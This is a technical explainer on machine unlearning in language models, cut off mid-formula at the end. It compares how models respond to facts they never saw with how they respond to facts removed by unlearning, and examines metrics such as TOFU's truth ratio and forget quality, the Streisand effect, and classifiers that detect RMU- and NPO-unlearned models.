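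Removing a whole class unbalances even a balanced dataset. If a developer retrained a ten-class classifier without any cats, the constant solution would give cats zero and each of the other nine classes about 11 per cent. A uniform output would instead give cats 10 per cent. In practice, the retrained classifier might not revert to the constant solution, because cats look enough like dogs for it to classify them as dogs with some confidence.

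These outputs depend on the loss as well as the labels. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible choice, with 1 point for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten balanced classes, always choosing the same class earns an average reward of −3.5, so a network that has reverted to the constant solution abstains. The networks abstained more often as the inputs became less like the training data, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, even when they had the option.

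For a language model, the best constant prediction would be the overall frequency of each token in its training text. That distribution is far from uniform, because commas are much more common than fragments of rare words. But a question about an unfamiliar author is still ordinary English, and the model lacks only the fact needed to answer it.

### A language model that never saw the authors

TOFU's substitute for the retrained model is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned without the forget set. GPT-4o classed 74 per cent of this model's answers about the missing authors as hallucinations.

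Yuan and colleagues also measured how much the model's answers overlapped with the true ones. They used ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both answers and divides its length by the length of the true answer. The average was 0.41, even though the model had never seen the true answers.

The answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents shows how this can happen. The model wrote that her father is a makeup artist and her mother a research scientist, while the true answer is that he is a civil engineer and she is unemployed. The two sentences still share the author's name, "father", "a" and "and her mother" in the same order. That is 8 of the 21 words in the true answer if "Yun-Hwa" counts as two, which gives a score of 0.38. An unlearned model that scores close to zero on this measure has therefore lost much more than the facts.

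The 74 per cent figure describes the text the model wrote, not how confident it was. "Makeup" could have been the most likely token with a probability of only 3 per cent, so a model can invent answers often and still have high entropy at the knowledge token.

### Why next-token training produces plausible guesses

In training text, "The author was born in" is nearly always followed by a place or a date. When a place name comes next, a model that spreads its probability over the tokens that can begin a place name gets a much lower loss than one with a uniform output. Matching how often each place appears in similar sentences lowers the loss further. Where the model can't recall the fact, it therefore learns a distribution over plausible answers, weighted by how common they are. This is the optimal constant solution again, applied only to contexts that the model can't tell apart.

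Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none. Their argument turns a language model into a test of whether a statement is valid, by checking whether the model gives the statement a probability above a threshold. If half the test statements are valid and half are random errors, the model's rate of generating errors satisfies

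err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

where err_test is the error rate on the test, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. For each person there is one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones. If the training text does not contain the birthday, the test can do little better than chance, so err_test is close to one half. A well-calibrated model that states such birthdays will therefore be wrong nearly every time.

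If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model, one that has only had pretraining, to get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. They base this on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, many more have probably not appeared at all.

A model could avoid every error by always writing "I don't know", but it would be a poor model of its training text. A uniform distribution would also be a poor model, although Kalai and colleagues point out that it makes δ, their measure of calibration error, zero. Good calibration in their sense therefore doesn't distinguish a flat output from a plausible guess, but the ordinary training loss does, because it is high for a flat output.

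Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If a model had learned only that the answer is a date and gave every day equal probability, its entropy over the whole answer would be 5.9 nats. Real ignorance probably gives a less uniform distribution on most other questions, and even here the distribution would be uniform only over dates.

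### Calibration before and after post-training

If base models guess in proportion to what is plausible, their probabilities should show how likely a guess is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues found early evidence of this (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). Their larger models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question, although replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer.

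Multiple-choice questions are a special case because a single token is the whole answer. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same but use different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled several answers to each question and used another language model to group them by meaning. They measured the model's confidence as the share of answers with the most common meaning. On four datasets, with models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, this confidence matched accuracy well when base models answered in a word or a sentence.

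Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. Suppose a model gives its top answers 70 per cent probability on a group of questions, but only 60 per cent of those answers are right. It could lower its loss by giving them slightly less probability, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. This requires the model to predict how likely it is to give a "Paris"-type answer before it writes the first word, though it doesn't need to identify the correct answer. The prediction may be harder when the model reasons at length first, and chain-of-thought reasoning did break the calibration.

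If a base model never saw a fact and can't infer it, its repeated answers about that fact should mostly disagree with each other but still be of the right type. An examiner without access to the probabilities could compare these answers with an unlearned model's by asking both models the same question many times.

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, weakens this link. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) cites an earlier finding that instruction tuning pushed label probabilities towards the extremes in a two-option task. An assistant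 may therefore have low entropy on a fact it never saw, and an examiner who expects an ignorant model to be uncertain could mistake its confident guess for knowledge.

Some of the lost information may be easy to recover. Kadavath and colleagues could correct the miscalibration from reinforcement learning by changing the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature flattens every output without changing the order of the options.

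### How fine-tuning sets the default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested directly how post-training affects answers to unfamiliar questions. Some fine-tuning examples depend on facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. The model may not manage to learn the right answer to each of these, but it can lower its average loss by learning the kind of answer they have in common. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess":

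P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar examples, and s_i is the target answer or reward for example i. The formula has the same form as the optimal constant solution. The default reflects all the training labels in a network without pretraining, but the labels of the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples in a fine-tuned language model.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For unfamiliar questions, the correct answers in the first version's training data were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while in the second's half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's output approached a uniform distribution over the four letters, which has the maximum entropy of 1.39 nats. The second's approached 50 per cent B and 50 per cent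 C, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer trivia questions from TriviaQA in free text. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model learned to say that instead. In a third version, they used just as many "I don't know" answers but assigned them to questions at random. That model learned how often to say "I don't know", but said it about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

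Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. A model got 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess on a four-option question scored −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

These experiments explain much of what the TOFU model did. Its fine-tuning examples answered every question about the other fictitious authors, none of whom it had seen in pretraining, so it learned to respond to unfamiliar names with confident biographical detail. If the examples had included "I don't know" answers for some of those authors, the model could have responded differently with the same gap in its knowledge. The retrained model is therefore a standard for real ignorance only if it has had the same post-training as the model being tested.

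Kang and colleagues also report that models tend to produce nonsense when a prompt's style is unlike their fine-tuning data, and plausible errors when the style is familiar and only the facts are missing. An ordinary question about an obscure author is familiar in style, so a jumble of alphabets in reply is unlikely to come from ignorance alone.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked beyond outputs for signs of recognition inside Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

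Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four types of entity. One feature for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown entities were more active on these songs and the features for known entities were less active, although some of the titles may still have been in the training data.

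Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by changing their strength in the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening an unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. The model normally refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but strengthening a known-entity feature led it to make up an answer. The researchers had found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, so post-training seems to have taught the model to refuse based on a distinction that the base model already made.

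The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, copy facts from an entity's name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening an unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known entities.

Recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence from Lindsey and colleagues that models recognise an entity through a separate mechanism from those that retrieve information about it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused by default, and known-entity features suppressed the refusal, according to a summary in *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Such a model may make things up when it recognises a name but lacks the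 requested fact. The post also reports that Gemma 2 2B, working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

If a model never saw an author in training, it should process the name as unfamiliar and lack facts about the author. Unlearning might produce only one of these effects. For example, it might flatten the answer probabilities while the name still activates a known-entity feature. An examiner with access to the model's internal activity could look for this mismatch, but a similar one would appear without unlearning if the model had never learned a particular fact about a famous person.

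Models don't reliably report when they don't recognise something. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. They also found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation". The feature's strength just before the model answered a question separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 73 per cent, which is better than chance but too weak to judge an individual answer.

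### Refusals and guesses

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why assistants often answer even when they have signs that they shouldn't. The researchers tested ten models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer and on questions about passages that lacked the necessary information. They measured logits before the model wrote anything, and subtracted the logit of the most likely abstaining token, such as the start of "I don't know", from that of the most likely answering token. A positive difference means that the answering token is more likely. In one example the difference was 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one.

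The sign of the difference predicted what the models did in 97.6 per cent of cases. Its size separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 81 per cent, so the models carried information about which questions they could answer. They still leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to a small set of components. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

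Many of these questions have no answer for anyone, so they differ from questions about facts missing from the training data. But they show that an assistant can answer immediately even when it contains evidence that it should abstain.

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers evaluate them. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. When a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, guessing has the higher expected score, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

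Developers have not all responded to this incentive in the same way. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures whether models recognise particular names, found that some models often refused, while others, the "fluent hallucinators", always produced a confident-looking biography. Invented details about a removed author would be normal for a fluent hallucinator. A refusal would stand out from such a model, whereas it would be the ordinary response to an unfamiliar name from a model that often refuses.

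An examiner therefore needs to know how the particular model responds to names it cannot have seen. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, creates such names by combining parts of real ones, as in the supposed animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checks them against a reference list to make sure they don't exist. Any information a model gives about such an animal must be invented. The examiner can use the model's probabilities, refusals and guesses on these names as a baseline for judging its responses to material that someone may have removed.

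## How far induced uncertainty is from real ignorance

Xu and colleagues built a baseline of this kind by having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invent facts and write 50 questions and answers about them in the style of RWKU, the benchmark about real people. They compared these with 50 questions about real facts. For each question, they measured how a model that had not undergone unlearning distributed its probability at the knowledge token. The last column of the table gives the values for a uniform distribution over 128,000 tokens.

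| Average at the knowledge token | Memorised facts | Invented facts | Uniform output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.42 | 3.96 | 11.76 |
| Effective number of options | 4 | 52 | 128,000 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.000008 |
| Combined probability of the top five | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.00004 |

The effective number of options, *e* raised to the power of the entropy, is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. It was about 4 for memorised facts and 52 for invented facts. Real ignorance was much closer in entropy to knowledge than to uniform output, at 2.5 nats above the average for memorised facts and 7.8 nats below the maximum.

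However, the model gave one token the most probability, a few others less, and many others a little each, rather than spreading it evenly over 52 tokens. A distribution that matches the averages for invented facts might give 25 per cent to one token, 6.5 per cent to each of the next four, and about 0.3 per cent to each of some 180 others.

The standard deviation of the entropy was about 0.8 nats for invented facts and 0.9 for memorised ones. The two averages differed clearly, but the entropy on a single question could easily fall between them. Uniform output is easier to identify, because its entropy is more than nine standard deviations above the average for invented facts.

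The 3.96 nats figure comes from 50 questions and would differ for other kinds of fact. For example, the entropy of a model choosing between two possible tokens could not exceed 0.69 nats. An examiner would therefore need to measure the same model's entropy on invented facts of the same type as the removed ones.

### How much one sampled token could reveal

Suppose an examiner knows the distribution, P, that an ignorant model would have at a particular knowledge token. The examiner samples one token from a model and wants to know whether it came from P or from a uniform distribution, U. The evidence is the likelihood ratio, the token's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under the other.

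If the model really is ignorant, the average logarithm of this ratio is KL(P ‖ U), or log K − H(P), which is also the loss in maximum-entropy unlearning. With the measured entropy, this is 11.76 − 3.96 = 7.8 nats. A single token would therefore favour the right hypothesis by a geometric mean of *e*^7.8, or about 2,400, to 1.

The evidence is weaker in the other direction. If the ignorant model spreads 99 per cent of its probability evenly over 46 plausible tokens and the remaining 1 per cent evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, its entropy is 3.96 nats. Each plausible token is then about 2,750 times as likely under ignorance as under uniform output, and every other token is a hundredth as likely. A uniform model will almost always produce one of these other tokens, so a single sample from it favours uniform output over ignorance by only about 100 to 1. The evidence would be stronger if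 the ignorant model produced these tokens less often. Ratios from separate questions multiply, so two such samples from different questions would give 10,000 to 1.

This is an ideal case. An examiner never knows P exactly and would have to estimate it from invented facts or from similar models. The output of trained models also falls short of uniform, as it did for the model that Yuan and colleagues unlearned.

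Some methods do not aim for full uniformity. If KARU, the method of Xu and colleagues, spread all the probability evenly over the 50 most likely tokens, the entropy would be 3.91 nats, almost exactly the average for invented facts. But the most likely token would have a probability of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the invented facts. An examiner who measured only entropy could miss this difference, which checking the top token's probability would reveal.

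### Stopping short of ignorance

A method can also leave the model much more certain than a model that never saw the fact. RULE, an earlier reinforcement-learning method that KARU builds on, gives one reward for a whole answer and encourages refusals. Xu and colleagues found that, across 300 questions about Stephen King, RULE raised entropy by an average of 0.41 nats at knowledge tokens and 0.09 nats at other tokens.

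The gap between memorised and invented facts was 2.54 nats, and RULE covered only about a sixth of it. If the King facts had started at the average for memorised facts, the effective number of options would have risen from about 4 to 6, compared with 52 for invented facts. This comparison is rough because the King questions differ from the 50 real questions in the earlier measurement, and the model may have known more about King than about the people in those.

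RULE nevertheless did well on a test of the model's answers, reducing their overlap with the correct answers across RWKU from 76.9 to between 30 and 33, depending on the training algorithm. A refusal shares few words with a correct answer, whatever probabilities the model would have given to possible answers if it had gone on to answer. An examiner who reads only the replies could therefore mistake a model for ignorant even though its distribution over possible answers has hardly changed.

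### Scores that reward overshooting

Xu and colleagues raise entropy at knowledge tokens because entropy is higher for invented facts, but their loss contains no target of 3.96 nats or any other level. KARU's entropy term therefore keeps rewarding flatter predictions after the model passes the average for invented facts, although other parts of the training may limit the increase.

The same problem affects scoring. For PDU, the method that flattens logits while limiting damage to retained knowledge, Entesari and colleagues report a "forget success" score. This is the harmonic mean of one minus the probability of the original answers, one minus the word overlap with them, and the truth ratio. Uniform output would score almost exactly 1, while a retrained model scores much lower, partly because its invented answers share wording with the true ones.

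| Model | Before unlearning | Retrained | PDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Entesari and colleagues present the highest scores as the best. But if the aim is to match a retrained model, PDU came closest with the 1B model and far overshot the target with the others. They also point out that even retraining does not give an extremely low loss on the forget set, and that going further may be "overforgetting", which could make it easier for an attacker to reteach the model the removed data.

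### The truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU's main score avoids this problem because it compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, begin with the truth ratio, which measures how strongly a model prefers wrong answers to the right one. For a question q it is

R = [(1/5) Σ P(w_j | q)^(1/|w_j|)] / P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

Here a is a paraphrase of the right answer, w_1 to w_5 are wrong answers written to the same pattern, and |a| is the number of tokens in a. Taking the root gives an average probability per token, so an answer does not score lower simply because it is long. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the training answer unusually likely.

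One right answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a wrong version ends with "Romance". Suppose all the answers have ten tokens and differ in only one. If the model has learned the genre and gives each wrong token a thousandth of the right token's probability, the truth ratio is 0.001^(1/10), or 0.50. A model that has not learned the genre might give each wrong token four times the right token's probability, for a ratio of 1.15, or a quarter of it, for a ratio of 0.87. Its ratios therefore fall on both sides of 1, depending on whether the right genre happens to be a likely guess.

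Forget quality compares the two models' ratios over all the questions in the forget set. For every value r, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the share of each model's ratios that are at or below r. It then finds the largest difference between the two shares, D. The forget quality is the p-value of the test, the probability of getting a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With n questions for each model, it is roughly

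p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

A low p-value is evidence that the models differ. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned two different language models on the same authors, compared them on questions about those authors, and got a p-value of 0.90. When they used the forget set to compare a retrained model with one trained on everything, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. They chose the truth ratio over raw probabilities partly because two retrained models that differ only in random seed can give the same answer different probabilities.

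### Why uniform output fails the test

If a model's output is uniform, each token has probability 1/K, so every answer has an average probability per token of 1/K, whatever its length or meaning. The numerator and denominator of the truth ratio are therefore equal, so R is exactly 1 for every question.

A uniform model looks ideal on any single question because it has no preference between the truth and the alternatives, so its ratio R is 1. *GROM* (2026) explains that TOFU's scoring software averages the smaller of R and 1/R over the forget set, so a uniform model would get the highest possible score of 1. But the statistical test compares whole distributions, and a uniform model's identical ratios don't match a retrained model's, which vary from question to question.

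The uniform model's ratios all equal 1. If half of the retrained model's ratios are below 1 and half above, the largest difference D between the two cumulative distributions is 0.5. Any other split makes D larger. With D = 0.5, the approximation for p gives the best result that exactly uniform output could achieve on each of TOFU's three tasks. The last column shows the largest D that still passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

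| Share of authors removed | Questions | Best p-value for uniform output | Largest D that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.0001 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 4 × 10⁻²² | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.10 |

A method that fully reached the maximum-entropy target would therefore fail all three tasks. The failure could be even worse if the retrained model's ratios were all above 1 or all below 1. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) gives the lowest possible p-value for 200 questions as 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹, which occurs when the two sets of ratios do not overlap.

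### How PDU and PALU scored

Zhai and colleagues tested PDU and their own method, PALU, on the task that removes 5 per cent of the authors. PALU flattens only the most likely tokens at the start of each sensitive phrase. The researchers report forget quality and an average truth ratio for the forget set.

| | Llama-2-7B: forget quality | Llama-2-7B: truth ratio | Llama-3.1-8B: forget quality | Llama-3.1-8B: truth ratio |
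|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.51 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.48 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| PDU | 0.002 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| PALU | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

PDU failed the test with Llama-2-7B and passed it comfortably with Llama-3.1-8B. This may be because it raised the average truth ratio well above the retrained model's with Llama-2-7B, but only slightly above it with Llama-3.1-8B. Zhai and colleagues mark a higher truth ratio as better, so PDU's 0.76 ranks as the best value in its column even though it is the furthest above the retrained model's.

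The test depends on the whole distribution of ratios, and two distributions with similar averages can have different shapes. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, PALU's average was slightly further from the retrained model's than PDU's was, yet PALU's p-value was higher.

PDU's p-value of 0.52 also shows that training stopped well short of its target. Exactly uniform output could not have had a p-value above about 10⁻²¹ on this task. PDU passed the test because the model's preferences between right and wrong answers still varied from question to question, much as a retrained model's do. Longer training might bring the output closer to uniform and make the model fail the test.

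### What a high p-value does not prove

There is good evidence that these measures can detect remaining knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which evaluated many of the field's metrics, found the truth ratio highly faithful. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compared 13 metrics on a model that handles images and text. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test best separated models that had seen the target knowledge from models that had not, but the truth ratio held up better when the researchers compressed the models or trained them again on the removed material. However, it is harder to distinguish real ignorance from imitated ignorance than to detect remaining knowledge.

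A high p-value may reflect a small forget set. In the smallest task, the two models' shares could differ by 30 percentage points at some truth ratio and still pass the test. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, every method compared scored worse when the forget set grew from 1 to 5 per cent of the authors. The larger set makes the task harder and also makes any given difference easier to detect.

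The test also does not compare the models question by question. Suppose a retrained model has ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 on two questions, and an unlearned model has ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 on the same two. The test finds no difference because the two sets of ratios are identical, even though the models' ratios differ on both questions.

The truth ratio also doesn't depend on how likely the answers are overall. If unlearning makes the right answer and all the wrong ones a thousand times less likely per token, the ratio stays the same. This can matter in practice, as it did with PALU. Zhai and colleagues compared the loss on forgotten items with the loss on similar items that the model had never seen. With Llama-3.1-8B, a random forgotten item had the lower loss, and so looked more familiar, in only 14 per cent of pairs, compared with 36 per cent for the retrained model. The PALU model, which scored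 0.92 for forget quality, therefore assigned the forgotten answers unusually low probabilities, even compared with answers it had never seen. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to PALU's emphasis on suppressing the target knowledge over matching the retrained model.

The result also depends on which wording of the right answer the researchers use. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, applied gradient ascent to the smallest TOFU task. Forget quality improved by many orders of magnitude but stayed below the threshold, and the model still recited original answers word for word. The score was much worse when they calculated it from those original answers instead of the paraphrases.

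### Comparing the answers themselves

Cho and colleagues propose a measure that does not need a fixed set of answers. FADE (functional alignment for distributional equivalence) samples 100 answers to each question from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned one, then calculates how likely each model finds the other's answers:

FADE = E_retrained[log(p_r / p_u)] + E_unlearned[log(p_u / p_r)]

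Here p_r and p_u are an answer's probabilities under the retrained and unlearned models, and E is an average over answers sampled from the model named. The measure sums the two KL divergences, so it is near zero only if each model readily produces the other's answers. Since training is partly random, Cho and colleagues also compared retrained models with each other to see how much difference to expect.

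Cho and colleagues repeatedly found that retrained models had learned to make similar guesses about answers they had not seen. One example is the TOFU question about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, who is a civil engineer. One retrained model gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a probability of about 15 per cent, and two others gave it 41 and 18 per cent. They agreed less on "a professional videographer", which received about 30 per cent from the first model and 6 and 0.2 per cent from the other two.

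None of the five unlearning methods tested reproduced these guesses. DPO, which trains a model to prefer refusals to the original answers, came closest on this question, but it gave the videographer answer a probability of only about one in 1.8 million. It also failed to remove the fact, since its most likely answers included both a refusal and the statement that the father is a civil engineer. Gradient ascent gave the videographer answer a negative log probability of 1,856 nats. Uniform output would give about 59 nats if the phrase takes five tokens, so gradient ascent had pushed a plausible wrong answer far below chance.

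Cho and colleagues did not test a maximum-entropy method, but their results show that forget quality can be misleading. Inverted hinge loss came close to the best possible forget quality and utility on the largest TOFU task, yet the model repeated the word "the" when asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. None of the five methods reduced FADE to the level found between retrained models, and gradient ascent increased it as training went on.

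### The Streisand effect

Unlearning researchers use the term "Streisand effect" for removal that draws attention to the removed material. The name comes from the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

Evidence of the effect in image classifiers goes back several years. In *Boundary Unlearning* (2023), Chen, Gao and colleagues removed a whole class from classifiers of photographs and faces. One method they compared, random relabelling, gives each image to be forgotten a random class label and trains the model on the new labels. Because images of one class look alike, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving every label about the same probability. This pushes its outputs towards maximum entropy without an explicit entropy loss.

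A model retrained without one class had higher entropy on that class's images than a model trained on everything, but it assigned most of them to a few specific classes that they resembled. Random relabelling produced much higher entropy, with a distribution clearly different from the retrained model's. Chen and colleagues warn that this can make the forgotten images stand out more to an attacker and so reveal more about them.

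The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model never classified a forgotten image correctly, because it had no examples of the class to learn from. The model unlearned by random relabelling got 10.4 per cent right. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of incomplete removal, but random guessing among ten classes would give about the same accuracy.

Chen and colleagues' own method, Boundary Shrink, gives each forgotten image the label of a nearby class. It alters the image in the direction that increases the original model's error, then uses the class the model predicts as the new label. The resulting entropies were closer to those of the retrained model, and accuracy on the forgotten images fell to 5.9 per cent.

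In image generators, the effect can be seen without measuring probabilities. Cho and colleagues asked models to paint in the style of Van Gogh. Models fine-tuned without his work produced a recognisable but wrong style, consistently across training runs. Two unlearning methods instead produced images with hardly any style. An automatic classifier judged 98 to 100 per cent of these images not to be Van Gogh, which counts as nearly perfect removal. Yet FADE rose from 108 before unlearning to 209 with one method and 328 with the other, while two retrained models differed by only 1.9. Anyone who noticed that a model painted normally in other styles but lost all style when asked for Van Gogh could guess what its developer had removed.

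## Telling removed material from unseen material

Cho and colleagues could recognise the missing Van Gogh style because they knew what the developer had removed and could compare against retrained models. An examiner may have neither advantage. Researchers have therefore tried to build detectors, mostly small classifiers that learn the effects of unlearning from examples.

### How a detector works

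To build a detector, researchers need models whose history they know. They ask these models the same questions, record features of the responses, and label each response according to what happened to the model or the fact. They then train a classifier to predict the labels from the features. A fair test uses questions that were not used to train the classifier, and a harder one also uses new models or unlearning methods.

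The features an examiner can measure depend on their access to the model. A customer of a chat service may see only text, though some services also show the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can read all the logits, calculate the entropy, and inspect the activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers). They can also calculate gradients, which show how much training on a given question would change each weight.

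Some detectors judge whether a model has undergone unlearning, while others try to identify the removed items. High accuracy at either task is evidence that unlearning leaves a signature only if the experiment compares removed facts with unseen ones, or the unlearned model with one retrained without the removed material.

### Recognising an unlearned model

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish a language model from its unlearned version. They used four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and took the material to forget from WMDP, a benchmark about hazardous subjects such as biosecurity and cyberattacks.

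They tested two unlearning methods. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's activations on forgotten passages. Its forget loss is

L = ‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where M(x) is the activation at a chosen layer for passage x, v is a fixed random vector and c sets its length. Like a uniform target, this one is the same for every forgotten passage, but it applies to the model's internal activity and not to its probabilities.

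NPO (negative preference optimization) is closer to gradient ascent. If r is the probability of the original answer now, divided by its probability before unlearning, the loss simplifies to

L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant. At the start, when r is 1, this pushes the answer's log-probability down as strongly as gradient ascent does. The push weakens as r falls, so training is less likely to wreck the model.

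The unlearned models were easy to detect on hazardous subjects because they often wrote incoherently about them. Chen and colleagues were more interested in unrelated prompts, such as those in MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Yi-34B's answers to these questions looked about as fluent after RMU as before.

Detectors read either the text of a reply alone or the activations from which the model calculates its logits. In a text detector, an encoder turns the reply into a list of numbers, which a small neural network classifies. Chen and colleagues report that detection can exceed 90 per cent accuracy even on unrelated prompts, but for RMU this depends heavily on whether the detector has access to the activations. The accuracies in the following table come from two online tables compiled from the paper, Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* and *rmu unlearning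 detection*. The activation column gives the highest accuracy listed for each model. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Text of replies to MMLU questions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% | 99.5% |
| Yi-34B | 95.8% | 99.9% |

With Zephyr-7B, the text was almost useless for detecting unlearning, but the activations gave a nearly perfect result. The unlearning method mattered just as much. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, an online summary of the paper, gives a detection accuracy of 99 to 100 per cent from Zephyr-7B's text after NPO, and attributes this to NPO damaging the model's writing in general.

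Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect. The results for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B fit this, but Llama-3.1-8B was slightly easier to detect from its text than the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The four models also come from different developers, so they differ in much more than size.

The detectors' accuracy depended on which subjects their training examples covered. For Llama-3.1-8B after RMU, Papernotes reports that a text detector trained only on replies about hazardous subjects was right 95 per cent of the time on those subjects but only 52 per cent on MMLU questions. Replacing half of its training examples with replies to MMLU questions raised its accuracy on MMLU questions to 79 per cent. An examiner who wants to detect unlearning from ordinary conversation therefore needs to train the detector on ordinary replies from both an original model and an unlearned one.

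Detectors were also less accurate on models other than the one they had trained on. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on Llama-3.1-8B (test)* lists four detectors, each trained on a different model. One, presumably the detector trained on Llama, was right 99.6 per cent of the time. The others were right between 75 and 82 per cent of the time.

These classifiers could only label a model as the original or its unlearned version. Ordinary fine-tuning, on legal documents for example, also changes a model's activations, so a classifier that succeeds at this two-way choice might still mistake a fine-tuned model for an unlearned one. It might also fail to distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained without the hazardous material.

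### What the spectral analysis found

Chen and colleagues looked for the source of the signal with a spectral analysis. They put the activations from many replies into a matrix, with one row for each reply, and subtracted the average of each column. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the rows vary most. The most important direction, v₁, is the vector of length one that maximises

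Σ (a_i · v)²

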